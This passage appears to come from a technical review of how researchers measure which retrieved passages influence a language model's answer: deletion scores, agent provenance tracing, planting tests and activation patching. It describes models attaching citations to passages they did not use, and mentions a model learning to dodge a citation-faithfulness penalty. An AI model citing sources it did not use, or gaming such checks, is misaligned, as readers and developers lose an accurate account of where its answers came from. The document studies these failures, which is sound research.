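Both distributions are also conditional on the answer's earlier tokens. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions that don't overlap. One model answered "A mosquito has two wings" after reading a sentence that said mosquitoes have a pair of wings. When the researchers deleted the source sentence, the divergence was largest at the word "two".

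The divergence shows the size of a change but not its direction. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability of "1874" from 0.9 to 0.6, with the remaining probability on "1902", the divergence is 0.09 bits. The divergence is the same if deleting a misleading sentence raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.9. A leave-one-out score would be positive in the first case and negative in the second.

Li and colleagues counted how often the top-scoring sentence was one marked as supporting the answer in three question-answering datasets. This measures whether the sentence supports the answer, not whether it influenced the model's output. They report an average improvement in accuracy of about 10.7% over other methods, including ContextCite, and speeds up to three times higher.

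ARC-JSD runs the model once per sentence and once on the full context, while ContextCite can work with 32 runs. Li and colleagues calculate ContextCite's compute as proportional to 32², but the compute for each run depends on how much text the model reads, not on the number of other runs. Their longest contexts averaged 94 sentences. By the usual estimate, 32 runs on half of such a context take about a sixth as much compute as deleting all 94 sentences one by one, as ARC-JSD does.

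When every sentence has a divergence below 0.02 bits, Li and colleagues propose reporting that the model used no passage. They reason that the model must have answered from memory or received irrelevant text. But two passages with the same fact, as in the lighthouse example, would also both score near zero.

Repeated facts can also drop out of the datasets used to test such methods. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a procedure that masks parts of a page to find the part an answer depends on, and discards ambiguous cases. Among questions the researchers had annotated, the procedure kept 68% of those whose fact appeared once but only 37% (11 of 30) of those whose fact was repeated.

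### Distractors on the same topic

A score that only compares texts can look like a good measure of influence if the test is too easy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, using sets of 3 to 24 passages. In each set, two passages contained different answers and the rest were distractors. They measured how well each score separated the answer passages from the distractors.

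In the first version, the distractors came from searches on unrelated subjects. With 24 passages, BM25 and vector similarity both had AUROCs close to 1, while leave-one-out reached only 0.829.

In the second version, the distractors were on the same topic as the question but did not contain an answer. With three passages, BM25 fell to 0.444 and vector similarity to 0.484, both about chance. Leave-one-out scored 0.876 with three passages and 0.824 with 24, so the type of distractor hardly affected it.

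BM25 and vector similarity compared each passage with the question without using the generator, so they would have done equally well in the first version even if the generator had ignored every passage. High agreement with relevance labels is therefore weak evidence that a score measures influence, unless the test includes passages that look relevant but could not have supplied the answer.

The second version is a better test, but it still doesn't directly measure whether the generator used a passage. A passage counted as a correct choice if it contained an answer, but the generator may have overlooked that answer or already known it, so some of leave-one-out's apparent errors could be accurate results.

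Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested sets in which other passages could substitute for the two chosen ones. They measured what share of the intended answers appeared in the two top-scoring passages. Leave-one-out covered 79.2% of the answers, 14.4 percentage points more than a random ranking. ContextCite beat the random ranking by 10.5 points, and BM25 did no better than random. So leave-one-out can be useful when passages overlap, even though it fails on exact duplicates.

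### Less influence per passage in longer prompts

Each passage became less likely to have a measurable influence as the number of passages, k, grew. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate an elasticity of −0.68, so the share of passages that count as used is roughly proportional to k^−0.68. Doubling k lowers that share by about 38%, but the number of passages used still rises by about a quarter.

The evidence does not establish their claim that this dilution is an unavoidable limit on a model's attention. Their scores sum to one across the passages, so the average score has to fall as passages are added. Lower-ranked passages are also less useful, so even an ideal reader would use a smaller share of them. On one dataset of ambiguous questions, a passage contained an answer 46.9% of the time if it ranked in the top five and 21.1% if it ranked from 11th to 30th.

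In sets of passages from ordinary retrieval, the elasticity also varied, from −0.43 to −0.67, depending on how much the passages repeated one another. A fixed cut-off for calling a passage "used" would therefore mean different things in prompts of different lengths.

### Influence that passes through earlier steps

Holding the output fixed can hide a source's influence on part of an answer. *ContextCite* gives the example of a model that reads someone's year of birth and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Deleting the source lowers the probability of the first sentence but may not affect the second, because the model can calculate the age from the first sentence, which is still in the fixed output.

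The problem is greater with agents, which search, call tools and summarise the results over many turns. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer in turn 28 that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The agent had decided this in turn 24, using the health reason the customer gave in turn 23 and an insurance record from turn 9, which it had found through a user ID from turn 3. A method that scored all earlier turns at once gave the highest score to turn 27, a cancellation notice that did not mention insurance.

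Tang and colleagues call this failure "provenance collapse". The final statement draws on an intermediate turn that already contains the information, so the original source gets a low score. Their method, Tokengeist, works backwards:

1. It scores every earlier sentence for its influence on the statement, and gives each turn the score of its best sentence.
2. It selects the three highest-scoring turns.
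3. It stops at a turn written by the user or the system. From a tool's result, it goes to the turn in which the agent called the tool. For any other turn by the agent, it repeats the procedure with that turn as the text to explain.
4. It removes weak links and returns a graph of the turns that led to the statement.

Tokengeist can use any scoring method in the first step. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of conversations between users and agents, with average attention weights as the scores. "Sources found" is the share of original sources that the method reached. Edge F1 combines the share of reported links that were correct with the share of correct links that the method found.

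| Conversations | Sources found, one pass | Sources found, Tokengeist | Edge F1, one pass | Edge F1, Tokengeist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFETTI | 34.6% | 92.6% | 39.5 | 72.1 |
| TauBench | 18.6% | 89.1% | 20.3 | 52.5 |

The automatic link from a tool's result to its call explains between a third and a half of the gain in edge F1, but almost none of the gain in sources found. Most of the gain in sources comes from repeating the scoring step, which helped even when the score only compared texts. With that score, Tokengeist found 76.5% of the sources on TauBench, up from 39.8% in one pass. Finding the right source is therefore not strong evidence that the method measured influence. The text-comparison score was much worse at identifying the links, with an edge F1 of 14.7.

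Language models produced the reference graphs, and people reviewed a sample and settled some disagreements. The graphs record where information plausibly came from, but nobody confirmed the links by changing a source and rerunning the agent. On TauBench, the attention weights came from a different model than the GPT-4.1 agent that wrote the conversations. When Tokengeist moves back to an intermediate turn, it explains the whole turn, so it can include sources for details that the final statement never used. An experimenter could check a proposed path by editing the insurance record in turn 9 and letting the agent continue.

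### Objections to deletion scores

Deleting text can leave a prompt unlike anything the model would normally receive. It can also change the meaning of the text that remains. *ContextCite* gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie, so the score no longer measures the contribution of the deleted sentence alone.

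This is less of a problem with whole passages, because a retriever could easily have returned two passages instead of three. Liu, Wang and colleagues also tried replacing each passage with neutral text of the same length, to keep the others in position. The gain over a random ranking was 13.4 points, close to the 14.4 from deletion, so shifts in position explain little of their result. Methods that delete half of the context at once, such as ContextCite, produce stranger prompts and should be checked separately.

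A second objection is that scoring a fixed output does not show what the model would have written without the passage. Deleting A might lead the model to write "in 1874" instead of "1874", which would lower the probability of the original output without changing the answer. Or the probability of "1874" might fall from 0.9 to 0.6, and the model would probably still give the same answer.

Regenerating the answer also has problems. When Liu, Wang and colleagues had the model write a new response for each number of passages, longer prompts led to longer and more cautious responses, and up to 37% of the distractors counted as used. Some of these distractors may have affected the wording, so they may not all be errors. When the researchers scored the same text each time, the rate stayed close to the intended level.

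The two approaches can complement each other. Trinh and colleagues first use a scoring method to rank parts of the context, then check the ranking by having the model answer with only the top-ranked parts and again without them. In one test with Llama 3 8B, the top two parts according to a method called TokenShapley provided 59% of the context's benefit to accuracy on their own, but removing them eliminated only 19% of it, evidently because other parts could supply much of the same information.

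Scores also depend on how the experimenter divides the text. *ContextCite* predicted the effects of deletion less accurately when it scored single words instead of sentences, perhaps because words depend more strongly on one another. Dividing the text differently can also change Shapley values, even when the text and the model's behaviour stay the same. In the example with duplicates, A and B each receive 0.35. If B contains two sentences that both state the year, and the experimenter scores them separately, the three sources receive 0.233 each, so B's total rises to 0.467 and A's share falls by a third.

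A publisher paid by Shapley value could exploit this by splitting a document into several repetitive ones. One remedy is to choose the units before scoring, based on what someone might remove or correct. Another is to treat passages that state the same fact as one unit. Deleting A and B together lowers the probability of "1874" by 0.7 however many sentences they contain, but the result no longer shows which of the two the model used.

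## Whether citations name the passages that were used

Many retrieval-augmented models cite their sources by adding a passage number to each statement. A citation takes much less compute than a leave-one-out score, because the model writes it along with the answer. The model produces citations by predicting tokens, like the rest of its text, so it can cite a passage that it did not use. Readers may still take the citation to mean that the statement came from that passage.

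### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The cited document is one of those the model retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document causally affected the statement.

A citation that meets only the first two is correct but not faithful. This can happen through post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from parametric memory and then looks for a document that matches the answer, perhaps just by finding the same words. Such a citation can also be incorrect. For example, a model that knows the capital of Germany might cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

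Researchers disagree about what a model should cite when it can answer without the retrieved documents. Wallat and colleagues think it should cite its own memory or leave the citation out. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, argue that citations exist so readers can verify a response, so a model should cite a relevant document even for facts it could state without one. The better policy depends on what the citation is for. A reader checking whether a statement is true needs a document that supports it, while a developer tracing the cause of a wrong answer needs a faithful citation, one that names the document the model used.

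Most evaluations measure whether the cited passages support the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych, for example, measured how much of the necessary evidence a model cited when its answer was right. GPT-5.2 cited all of it on questions that needed one document, but only 87.0% on questions that needed two to four. As a baseline, they gave a dense retriever the question and the correct answer and had it pick the evidence. It found 99.4% and 100% on the two sets of single-document questions. The retriever did not help write the answers, so a high score on this measure can't show that a model's citations name the passages it used.

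Automatic checks of support have the same limitation. They typically use an entailment model, which predicts whether a statement follows from a passage. Its output depends only on those two texts, which can be identical whether the generator took the fact from the passage or from its parameters.

Abbas and colleagues tested such a check on answers whose origin they had established by changing values in the passages. For six generators, its AUROC for separating answers drawn from memory from those drawn from the passages was between 0.45 and 0.55, no better than chance. They attribute this to models that answer from memory and then cite a passage that agrees with the answer. This explanation doesn't fit their experiment, because the edits had removed the original value from every passage. A passage cited for an answer from memory therefore gave a different value, which a good entailment model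 should have detected. Three other entailment models did no better, so the result is mainly evidence that these checkers are weak. The explanation is a good one for unedited passages, where even a perfect checker could fail to separate the two kinds of answer.

### How often support fails in Google's AI summaries

In deployed search tools, many citations do not even support the claims they are attached to. Two groups measured this for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, submitted trending searches over 40 days and split the summaries into individual claims. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations.

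| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 55,393 trending queries | 3,611 health questions |
| Dates | March and April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Text checked | 98,020 claims | 12,175 cited statements |
| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi, an 8-billion-parameter classifier |
| Supported | 89.0% | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not mention 7.0% of claims and contradicted 2.7%. For another 1.4%, the pages disagreed with one another. In 41.9% of the summaries, every claim was supported. The total of 11.0% unsupported claims may be too high, because the researchers did not collect pages from social media. If those pages supported every claim counted as unsupported in the summaries that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers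 read them. However, the researchers compared each claim with all the pages cited in the summary, so a claim could count as supported even if the citation beside it pointed to the wrong page.

Agnoli and colleagues found much less support, an estimated 56.7% after correcting for HallOumi being stricter than human coders, with a wide confidence interval of 45.3% to 68.6%. A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Agnoli and colleagues attribute the gap to their harder questions and the different checker. The subject matter is an unlikely cause, because health had the highest support rate of any topic in Xu and colleagues' data, at 94.8%. Difficulty may explain only part of the gap, since even the simplest health questions had a support rate of 52.2% before correction. Agnoli and colleagues also checked statements against the pages cited for them, which is stricter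 than comparing each claim with every cited page.

Agnoli and colleagues had a language model grade the summaries against criteria written by physicians. The share of supported statements had almost no correlation with accuracy and completeness (0.01), and summaries without citations scored about as well as those with them. Google's model may answer largely from its weights, or the system may write the answer first and then find pages to match. Agnoli and colleagues mention both explanations and say their data cannot distinguish them. Comparing answers written with and without retrieval would help to do so.

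### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalisation by changing the documents. They reasoned that adding irrelevant text to the prompt should not change a faithful citation as long as the answer stays the same. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer from retrieved documents.

The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from Natural Questions with five retrieved documents and adds citations.
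2. The researchers take a short statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".
3. They append it to a document that the model had not cited for that statement.
4. The model answers again, and they check whether it now cites the doctored document for the statement.

In the lighthouse example, the model might answer "1874" and cite passage A, the history of the harbour. The experimenter would add "1874" to the end of passage C, which is about the ferry, and check whether the model now cites C.

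| Document that received the words | Questions | Share citing the doctored document |
|---|---|---|
| Random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| Document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

These percentages cover only cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. When the doctored document was a random one, the model cited it in 116 of 936 such cases.

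A few planted words evidently attract citations much more often when the rest of the document is relevant. The comparison is not exact, however, because the researchers added the random document to the original five but edited the other documents in place, so the number of documents also differed.

The way Command R+ writes citations may also have affected the results. Cohere's prompt has the model predict which documents are relevant and which it should cite, write an answer without citations, and then write the answer again with them. The model therefore adds citations to an answer it has already written, which may make it more likely to choose them by matching words.

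### Why 57% is not the share of unfaithful citations

Wallat and colleagues summarise their result by saying that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Others have repeated this figure as a fact about ordinary use. For instance, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives it as the share of citations in current systems that models attach after answering from memory.

Command R+ cited a document 57% of the time after someone planted words from the model's own answer in it. This figure measures how easily planted text can attract a citation. Ordinary documents don't contain planted words, so the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary use could be higher or lower.

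Command R+ can also cite several documents for one statement, so it may sometimes have cited the doctored document alongside the original instead of replacing it. In those cases, the model still cited the document that supported its answer.

### Adding a control without planted words

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. They ran the model with the same passages but without the planted words, and subtracted the control rate from the planted rate:

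attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

They required exactly one citation per sentence, so a new citation had to replace the old one. From each cited sentence, they took the four consecutive words with the most letters. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article on Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a *Batman* television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

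The table shows how often the model cited the passage with the planted words, followed by the rate in the control. All figures are percentages. The first three datasets use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses other web text.

| Passage that received the words | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | 14.0 / 0 | 9.1 / 0 | 14.8 / 0 | 2.9 / 0 |
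| Taken from another question | 10.8 / 0 | 4.4 / 0 | 8.5 / 0.9 | 2.2 / 0.1 |
| Cited for another sentence, counting citations anywhere in the answer | 84.1 / 100 | 78.9 / 100 | 82.0 / 100 | 89.6 / 100 |
| Cited for another sentence, counting only the matching sentence | 13.0 / 0 | 13.0 / 0 | 19.7 / 0 | 10.8 / 0.2 |

The main test used retrieved passages that the model had not cited. Its control rate had to be zero because removing the planted words restored the original prompt, and the model always gave the same output for the same prompt. The attributable rates were therefore 14.0%, 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9%.

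The planted rates in the third row are high because Khan and Bhuyan chose passages that the model already cited somewhere in its answer, which made the control rate 100%. Without the control, the planted rates would look like evidence of very frequent post-rationalisation, but planting made the model somewhat less likely to cite the passages anywhere. When they counted only citations on the sentence that had supplied the planted words, the control rate fell to almost zero, and planting raised the citation rate by 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points. Only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

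Wallat and colleagues' 55% may still be valid despite this control, since they tried to count only citations for the original statement. If the model's output was repeatable, a control should also have given them a rate close to zero for documents the model had not cited at all. The lack of a control therefore probably does not explain why they found 57% where Khan and Bhuyan found 14% on Natural Questions.

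Some of the difference arises because they left out cases in which the statement did not reappear. If the model cited the doctored document in none of those cases, including them would lower 57% to between 36% and 40%. Khan and Bhuyan kept every case. In their control runs, the four chosen words appeared in 60% to 74% of answers even though nothing had been planted, so finding the words in an answer does not show that planting them had any effect. The rest of the difference may come from the models, the number of citations allowed, the passages or the choice of words. Nobody has varied these one at a time.

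The low rate on RAGTruth also shows that one dataset isn't enough to establish a model's general rate. Unlike the other datasets, RAGTruth has web passages and longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan could not tell which difference mattered.

### Agents trained to give correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also asked whether training a model to find correct answers makes its citations more faithful. They tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. Each agent received a reward when its final answer matched a reference, and R-Search also received rewards for steps in its search. None of the rewards depended on citations.

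The researchers turned off the agents' own searches and gave all four models the same five passages for each question. The table shows how often each model cited a retrieved passage only after the researchers planted words in it.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
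| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

R-Search had a higher rate than the original model on every dataset, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth (3.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 4.8). It was no longer significant when citations anywhere in the answer counted. No other agent did significantly better than the original model.

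The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement. Seven points is half of the original model's rate on Natural Questions and more than its rate on RAGTruth. Based on the confidence interval for HAGRID, for example, ReSearch's rate could plausibly be as much as 4.9 points below the original model's, a reduction of a third.

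The agents had also been trained to search over several rounds, but here they had to answer from passages they had not chosen. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. If it tended to decline the questions on which citing was hardest, its rate would look better than it should. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because it included no model trained on the same data by another method.

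Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to training and penalising a model when its citation follows the planted words. This might work, but a model could also avoid the penalty by learning to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage, which is where the researchers always put them. Anyone who tries this should test the trained model with words planted in other places and in complete sentences.

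### What follows when a citation moves

The planting test is good evidence that citations follow strings of words. Planting four words moved a citation from an article on Heath Ledger to a plot summary of a television episode. Nothing else in the prompt changed, so the match in wording must have influenced the choice.

The model may have taken the answer from the article on Ledger, which remained in the prompt throughout, and then searched for a matching phrase when it had to add a citation. Khan and Bhuyan write that the model "knew the answer", but their experiment did not test whether the answer came from memory. They also describe about one citation in seven on Wikipedia questions as unfaithful. That rate has the same problem as the 57% figure because it comes from prompts with planted words.

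A citation that stays in place can still be unfaithful. On Natural Questions, 86% of the model's citations did not move to the doctored passage, but some of those answers may have come from memory, with a citation to the passage that fitted them best. The planting rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of unfaithful citations. Abbas and colleagues instead changed the facts in the passages, and attributed between 1.2% and 15.7% of answers to memory, depending on the model.

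The planted words may also make the passage give some support for the answer. "Heath Ledger plays the", at the end of a text about the Joker, could reasonably suggest that Ledger plays the Joker. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer only from the passages may be following instructions when it cites such a passage, but they did not check by hand how often this is the case. This explanation is less convincing for a bare name such as "Emperor penguin", which gives no information about the bird's size.

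Experimenters could reduce this problem by planting the same words in a sentence that makes an unrelated claim, such as "Heath Ledger plays the piano in this recording". If the citation still moved, support would be a poor explanation. They could also combine planting with a changed fact. In the lighthouse example, suppose that only passage A gives the year, and that the model begins to cite the ferry passage once "1874" is planted there. The experimenter then changes the year in A to 1891 and leaves "1874" in the ferry passage. An answer of "1891" with a citation to the ferry passage would show that the model had used one passage and cited another. If both passages were changed to 1891, the same answer would show only that the model had used the prompt, because either passage could have supplied the year.

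Wallat and colleagues note that the experiment also assumes the planted words change only the citation, not how the model produces its answer. If the model takes its answer from the doctored passage, the new citation could be faithful. They did not test this assumption, and suggest that researchers examine the model's internal states.

### How Llama-3.1-8B decides whether to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined those internal states in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used questions from PopQA and gave the model one short document at a time. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", one document stated that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other was a distractor, a sentence of the same structure about something else. The prompt told the model to cite the document if it used it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

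They compared the two runs by activation patching. Each layer of the model contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP, which transforms the information at each position. Patching copies the output of one of these components, called an activation, from one run into the same place in the other run and lets the model continue. If the model then becomes more likely to cite, the copied activation carried information that matters for citing.

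They measured the tendency to cite just after the answer, where the model can either open a bracket for a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. The measure is the model's raw score for the bracket minus its raw score for the full stop, before it converts scores to probabilities. When the researchers patch from the run with the supporting document into the run with the distractor, the effect is

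effect = (patched − distractor) / (supporting − distractor)

Suppose the difference is 4 with the supporting document and −2 with the distractor, a gap of 6. If patching one component raises the difference in the distractor run from −2 to 1, it closes 3/6 of the gap, so the effect is 0.5. The researchers also patched in the opposite direction to find components whose disruption stops the model from citing.

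Many components contributed to citing. Disrupting one attention head in the model's 16th layer removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but no single head could restore most of it, and individual heads typically restored 10% to 30%. Van Dort and Heuss compare this to a set of conditions that must all hold before the model cites.

Early in the process, the model matches the entity in the question with the same entity in the document. The first layer's MLP adds information at "Uganda" in the document, and the model passes this information to "Uganda" in the question. Replacing the activation at that second "Uganda" was enough to restore or disrupt citing, even though the question was worded the same in both runs. The activation seems to encode that the document mentions the same country. Components in the middle layers then process this information, and later ones raise the score of the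 bracket.

The researchers next multiplied the outputs of the important components by a fixed factor to see whether they could control citing:

- Multiplying by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations on selected PopQA questions, with almost no effect on the answers.
- Multiplying by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents, with slightly fewer correct answers.
- Across all of PopQA, larger factors produced more correct citations but also slightly more incorrect ones. A factor of 1.1 gave the best balance.

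The first result shows that the model's citations can change while its answers stay the same, so citing and answering are at least partly separable. The last result suggests that the components affect how readily the model cites more than how well it distinguishes good documents from bad ones.

The same components also affected citing in longer prompts. Before scaling, the model cited exactly the right documents 0.1% of the time on 6,808 HotpotQA questions with several documents. Scaling the components by 1.2 raised this to 2.4%. Both rates are low partly because the model sometimes wrote phrases such as "from Document 1" that the scoring did not count. Scaling also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to as much as 64%, so the components affect more than citations.

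Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies on shallow cues when it cites, and that this process may run in parallel with the one that produces the answer. The evidence for entity matching is fairly strong, but it comes from a test in which matching was a good strategy, because the supporting document mentioned the entity in the question and the distractor did not. A harder test would include a document stating that Uganda exports coffee, which names the right country but not its capital. If the model cited that document for "Kampala", it would be relying on the country's name even though the document doesn't support the answer.

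The evidence that citing and answering are separate processes is weaker. The activation at the answer was not among the most important for citing, as one would expect if the processes were separate. But the researchers did not identify the components that produce the answer, so they could not check whether these overlap with the components used for citing. They examined one model with 8 billion parameters and did all of their patching on prompts with a single document. In those prompts the model could only cite the document or not, whereas the planting tests manipulate which of several passages it cites.

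## Telling answers from memory apart from answers from the passage

A retriever often returns facts that were also in the model's training data, and the answer is then the same whether the model copied the fact from the passage or recalled it from memory. Researchers have therefore edited passages to disagree with what the model learned in training, and have looked for signs of the answer's source in the model's probabilities and internal activations.

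### Changing a value everywhere it appears

Abbas and colleagues applied entity substitution, which Longpre and colleagues had automated, to answers with citations. They gave a model a question and five retrieved passages, and looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it with a false number throughout the passages, including their titles, and asked again. If the model gave the false number, they attributed the answer to the passages. If it still gave the original number, they attributed the answer to memory, because that number was no longer in the prompt. They excluded cases where the question contained the number, and discarded the 19% to 24% of records in which the new answer gave neither number.

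The main test used 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions with answers a few sentences long.

| Model | Claims with a clear result | From memory | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

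The rate rose with size among the Qwen models, although the intervals for the three largest overlap. Llama-3.1-8B had nearly twice the rate of the Qwen model closest to it in size, so something other than size also affects the rate.

Qwen2.5-7B followed the edited passages even when they led to absurd answers, such as Apple releasing the first iPhone on June 29, 1967. One exception was a question about who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*. The edited passages dated the film to 1952, but the model dated it to 1977 and cited three of those passages. The label covers only the year, and the model may well have read the actor's name, Jerry Reed, in the passages.

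The four largest models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as for their other answers.

The rates also depend on how far the edit moves the year.

| Size of the edit | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the main test) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model may reject a year that is two centuries off because it is implausible, even if the model relied on the passage before the edit. Abbas and colleagues therefore call what they measured "resistance to contradicting evidence", and consider the smallest edit the closest to a test of where an answer came from. With Qwen2.5-7B, the rate also depended on the prompt, rising from 5.4% with no worked examples to 12.6% with four. Changing the number of passages from one to ten made no significant difference.

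### The title error

In their first version of the experiment, Abbas and colleagues edited the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text, and the researchers would count "2016" as an answer from memory even if the model had copied it from the title.

A blind check of the labels revealed the problem. The checkers disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, 15 of them because the original value was still visible in a title or in the question. The same was true of between 31% and 95% of the answers first attributed to memory, depending on the model and dataset.

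| Model and dataset | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ASQA | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ASQA | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASQA | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ELI5 | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QAMPARI | 16.2% | 2.4% |

The error roughly doubled the rates for the two Qwen models on ASQA. It also made the results look more consistent than they were, because the uncorrected rates were similar across three quite different datasets. The corrected figures for ELI5 and QAMPARI are based on only four and three answers from memory, respectively.

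### A model that objects to its source

Qwen2.5-14B often flagged the edited passages as possibly wrong, which the experiment had not allowed for. When the passages gave 2029 as the year the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, the model answered with that year and citations, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. Abbas and colleagues counted an answer as an objection if it contained both the false and the original value and questioned the source. The 14B model produced 140 objections, a quarter of its records, compared with five from Llama-3.1-8B, one from Qwen2.5-7B and none from the smaller models.

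The model was doing more than spotting impossible dates. With edits of only two to five years, it still objected in 7.9% of records.

When an answer states the passage's false value but objects to it, Abbas and colleagues attribute the answer to the passage. Leaving these answers out would raise the 14B model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Three graduate students judged 120 of this model's answers, and their majority verdict matched the automatic labels 82.8% of the time. In 15 of the 20 mismatches, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it, and the students attributed the answer to memory. Such an answer takes its date from the passage and its doubt from memory, so neither label fits. If larger models object more often, as the increase from 7B to 14B hints, the method will need a third category.

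### Ten scores on the same claims

The substitution experiment requires a new answer for every claim. Abbas and colleagues tested whether ten scores that take less work to obtain could identify the answers that the experiment attributed to memory. The table gives the mean AUROC across the six models.

| What the score measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change at the disputed token when the passages are removed (two versions) | 0.79, 0.79 |
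| Change over the whole sentence when the passages are removed (two versions) | 0.70, 0.67 |
| Effect of deleting single passages, or of keeping only some (four versions) | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage entails the claim | 0.51 |
| TrustMargin, which compares likelihoods to choose between memory and passages | 0.46 |

To compute the best scores, the researchers run the model twice on the same answer, once with the passages and once without, and compare its predictions at the disputed token. Suppose two models each give "1874" a probability of 0.95 with the passages. Without them, the first model gives it 0.90 and the second gives it 0.05, so the log-probability falls by 0.05 in the first model and by 2.94 in the second. A small change suggests the answer came from memory. Abbas and colleagues' own score uses the change in entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability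 over possible tokens, and the other version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Scores for whole sentences do worse because they average over all the tokens, and in a typical sentence only one of about a dozen tokens is the disputed value.

Deletion scores have a different weakness. Removing a passage takes away support for a value without supplying a competing one, so it creates no conflict between sources. ContextCite, a deletion-based method, reached only 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, no better than chance.

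Abbas and colleagues also tested whether the model's confidence in the value, with the passages present and no comparison run, could show if an answer came from memory or from the passage. For five of the six models, it did no better than chance. Once a passage states the year, the model's confidence in it is high whether or not the model could give the year without the passage.

All these tests specified which token to score. When Abbas and colleagues instead scored every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers and used the most suspicious one, the AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

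### What the model knew and what it used

The best score measures whether the model already knew the answer. In the example, the first model gives "1874" a probability of 0.90 before it reads the passage, so its score will suggest memory even if it then copies the year from the passage. A better formula of the same kind would probably have the same limitation.

Abbas and colleagues split Qwen2.5-7B's claims by whether the model could produce the value without passages, to check how often it answers from memory when it can recall the value.

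| Without passages, the model | Claims | Attributed to memory | AUROC of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave the value | 220 | 29 (13.2%) | 0.651 |
| did not give the value | 205 | 6 (2.9%) | 0.812 |

Most answers from memory concerned values that the model could already give, but it followed the edited passages on 191 of the 220 such values. The score worked least well for identifying which of these values the model had taken from memory. The higher AUROC in the second row is based on only six answers.

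In ordinary use, the model would already know many of the facts in its passages, and nothing would contradict them. A detector of this kind would then give its highest scores to well-known facts, including those the model had copied from the passages.

### Why flagging did not pay

A developer could add a warning to each claim that a detector attributes to memory. Suppose that missing an answer from memory costs c times as much as a false warning, and that a share P of the warnings are correct. The average gain per warning is

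P·c − (1 − P) = P(1 + c) − 1

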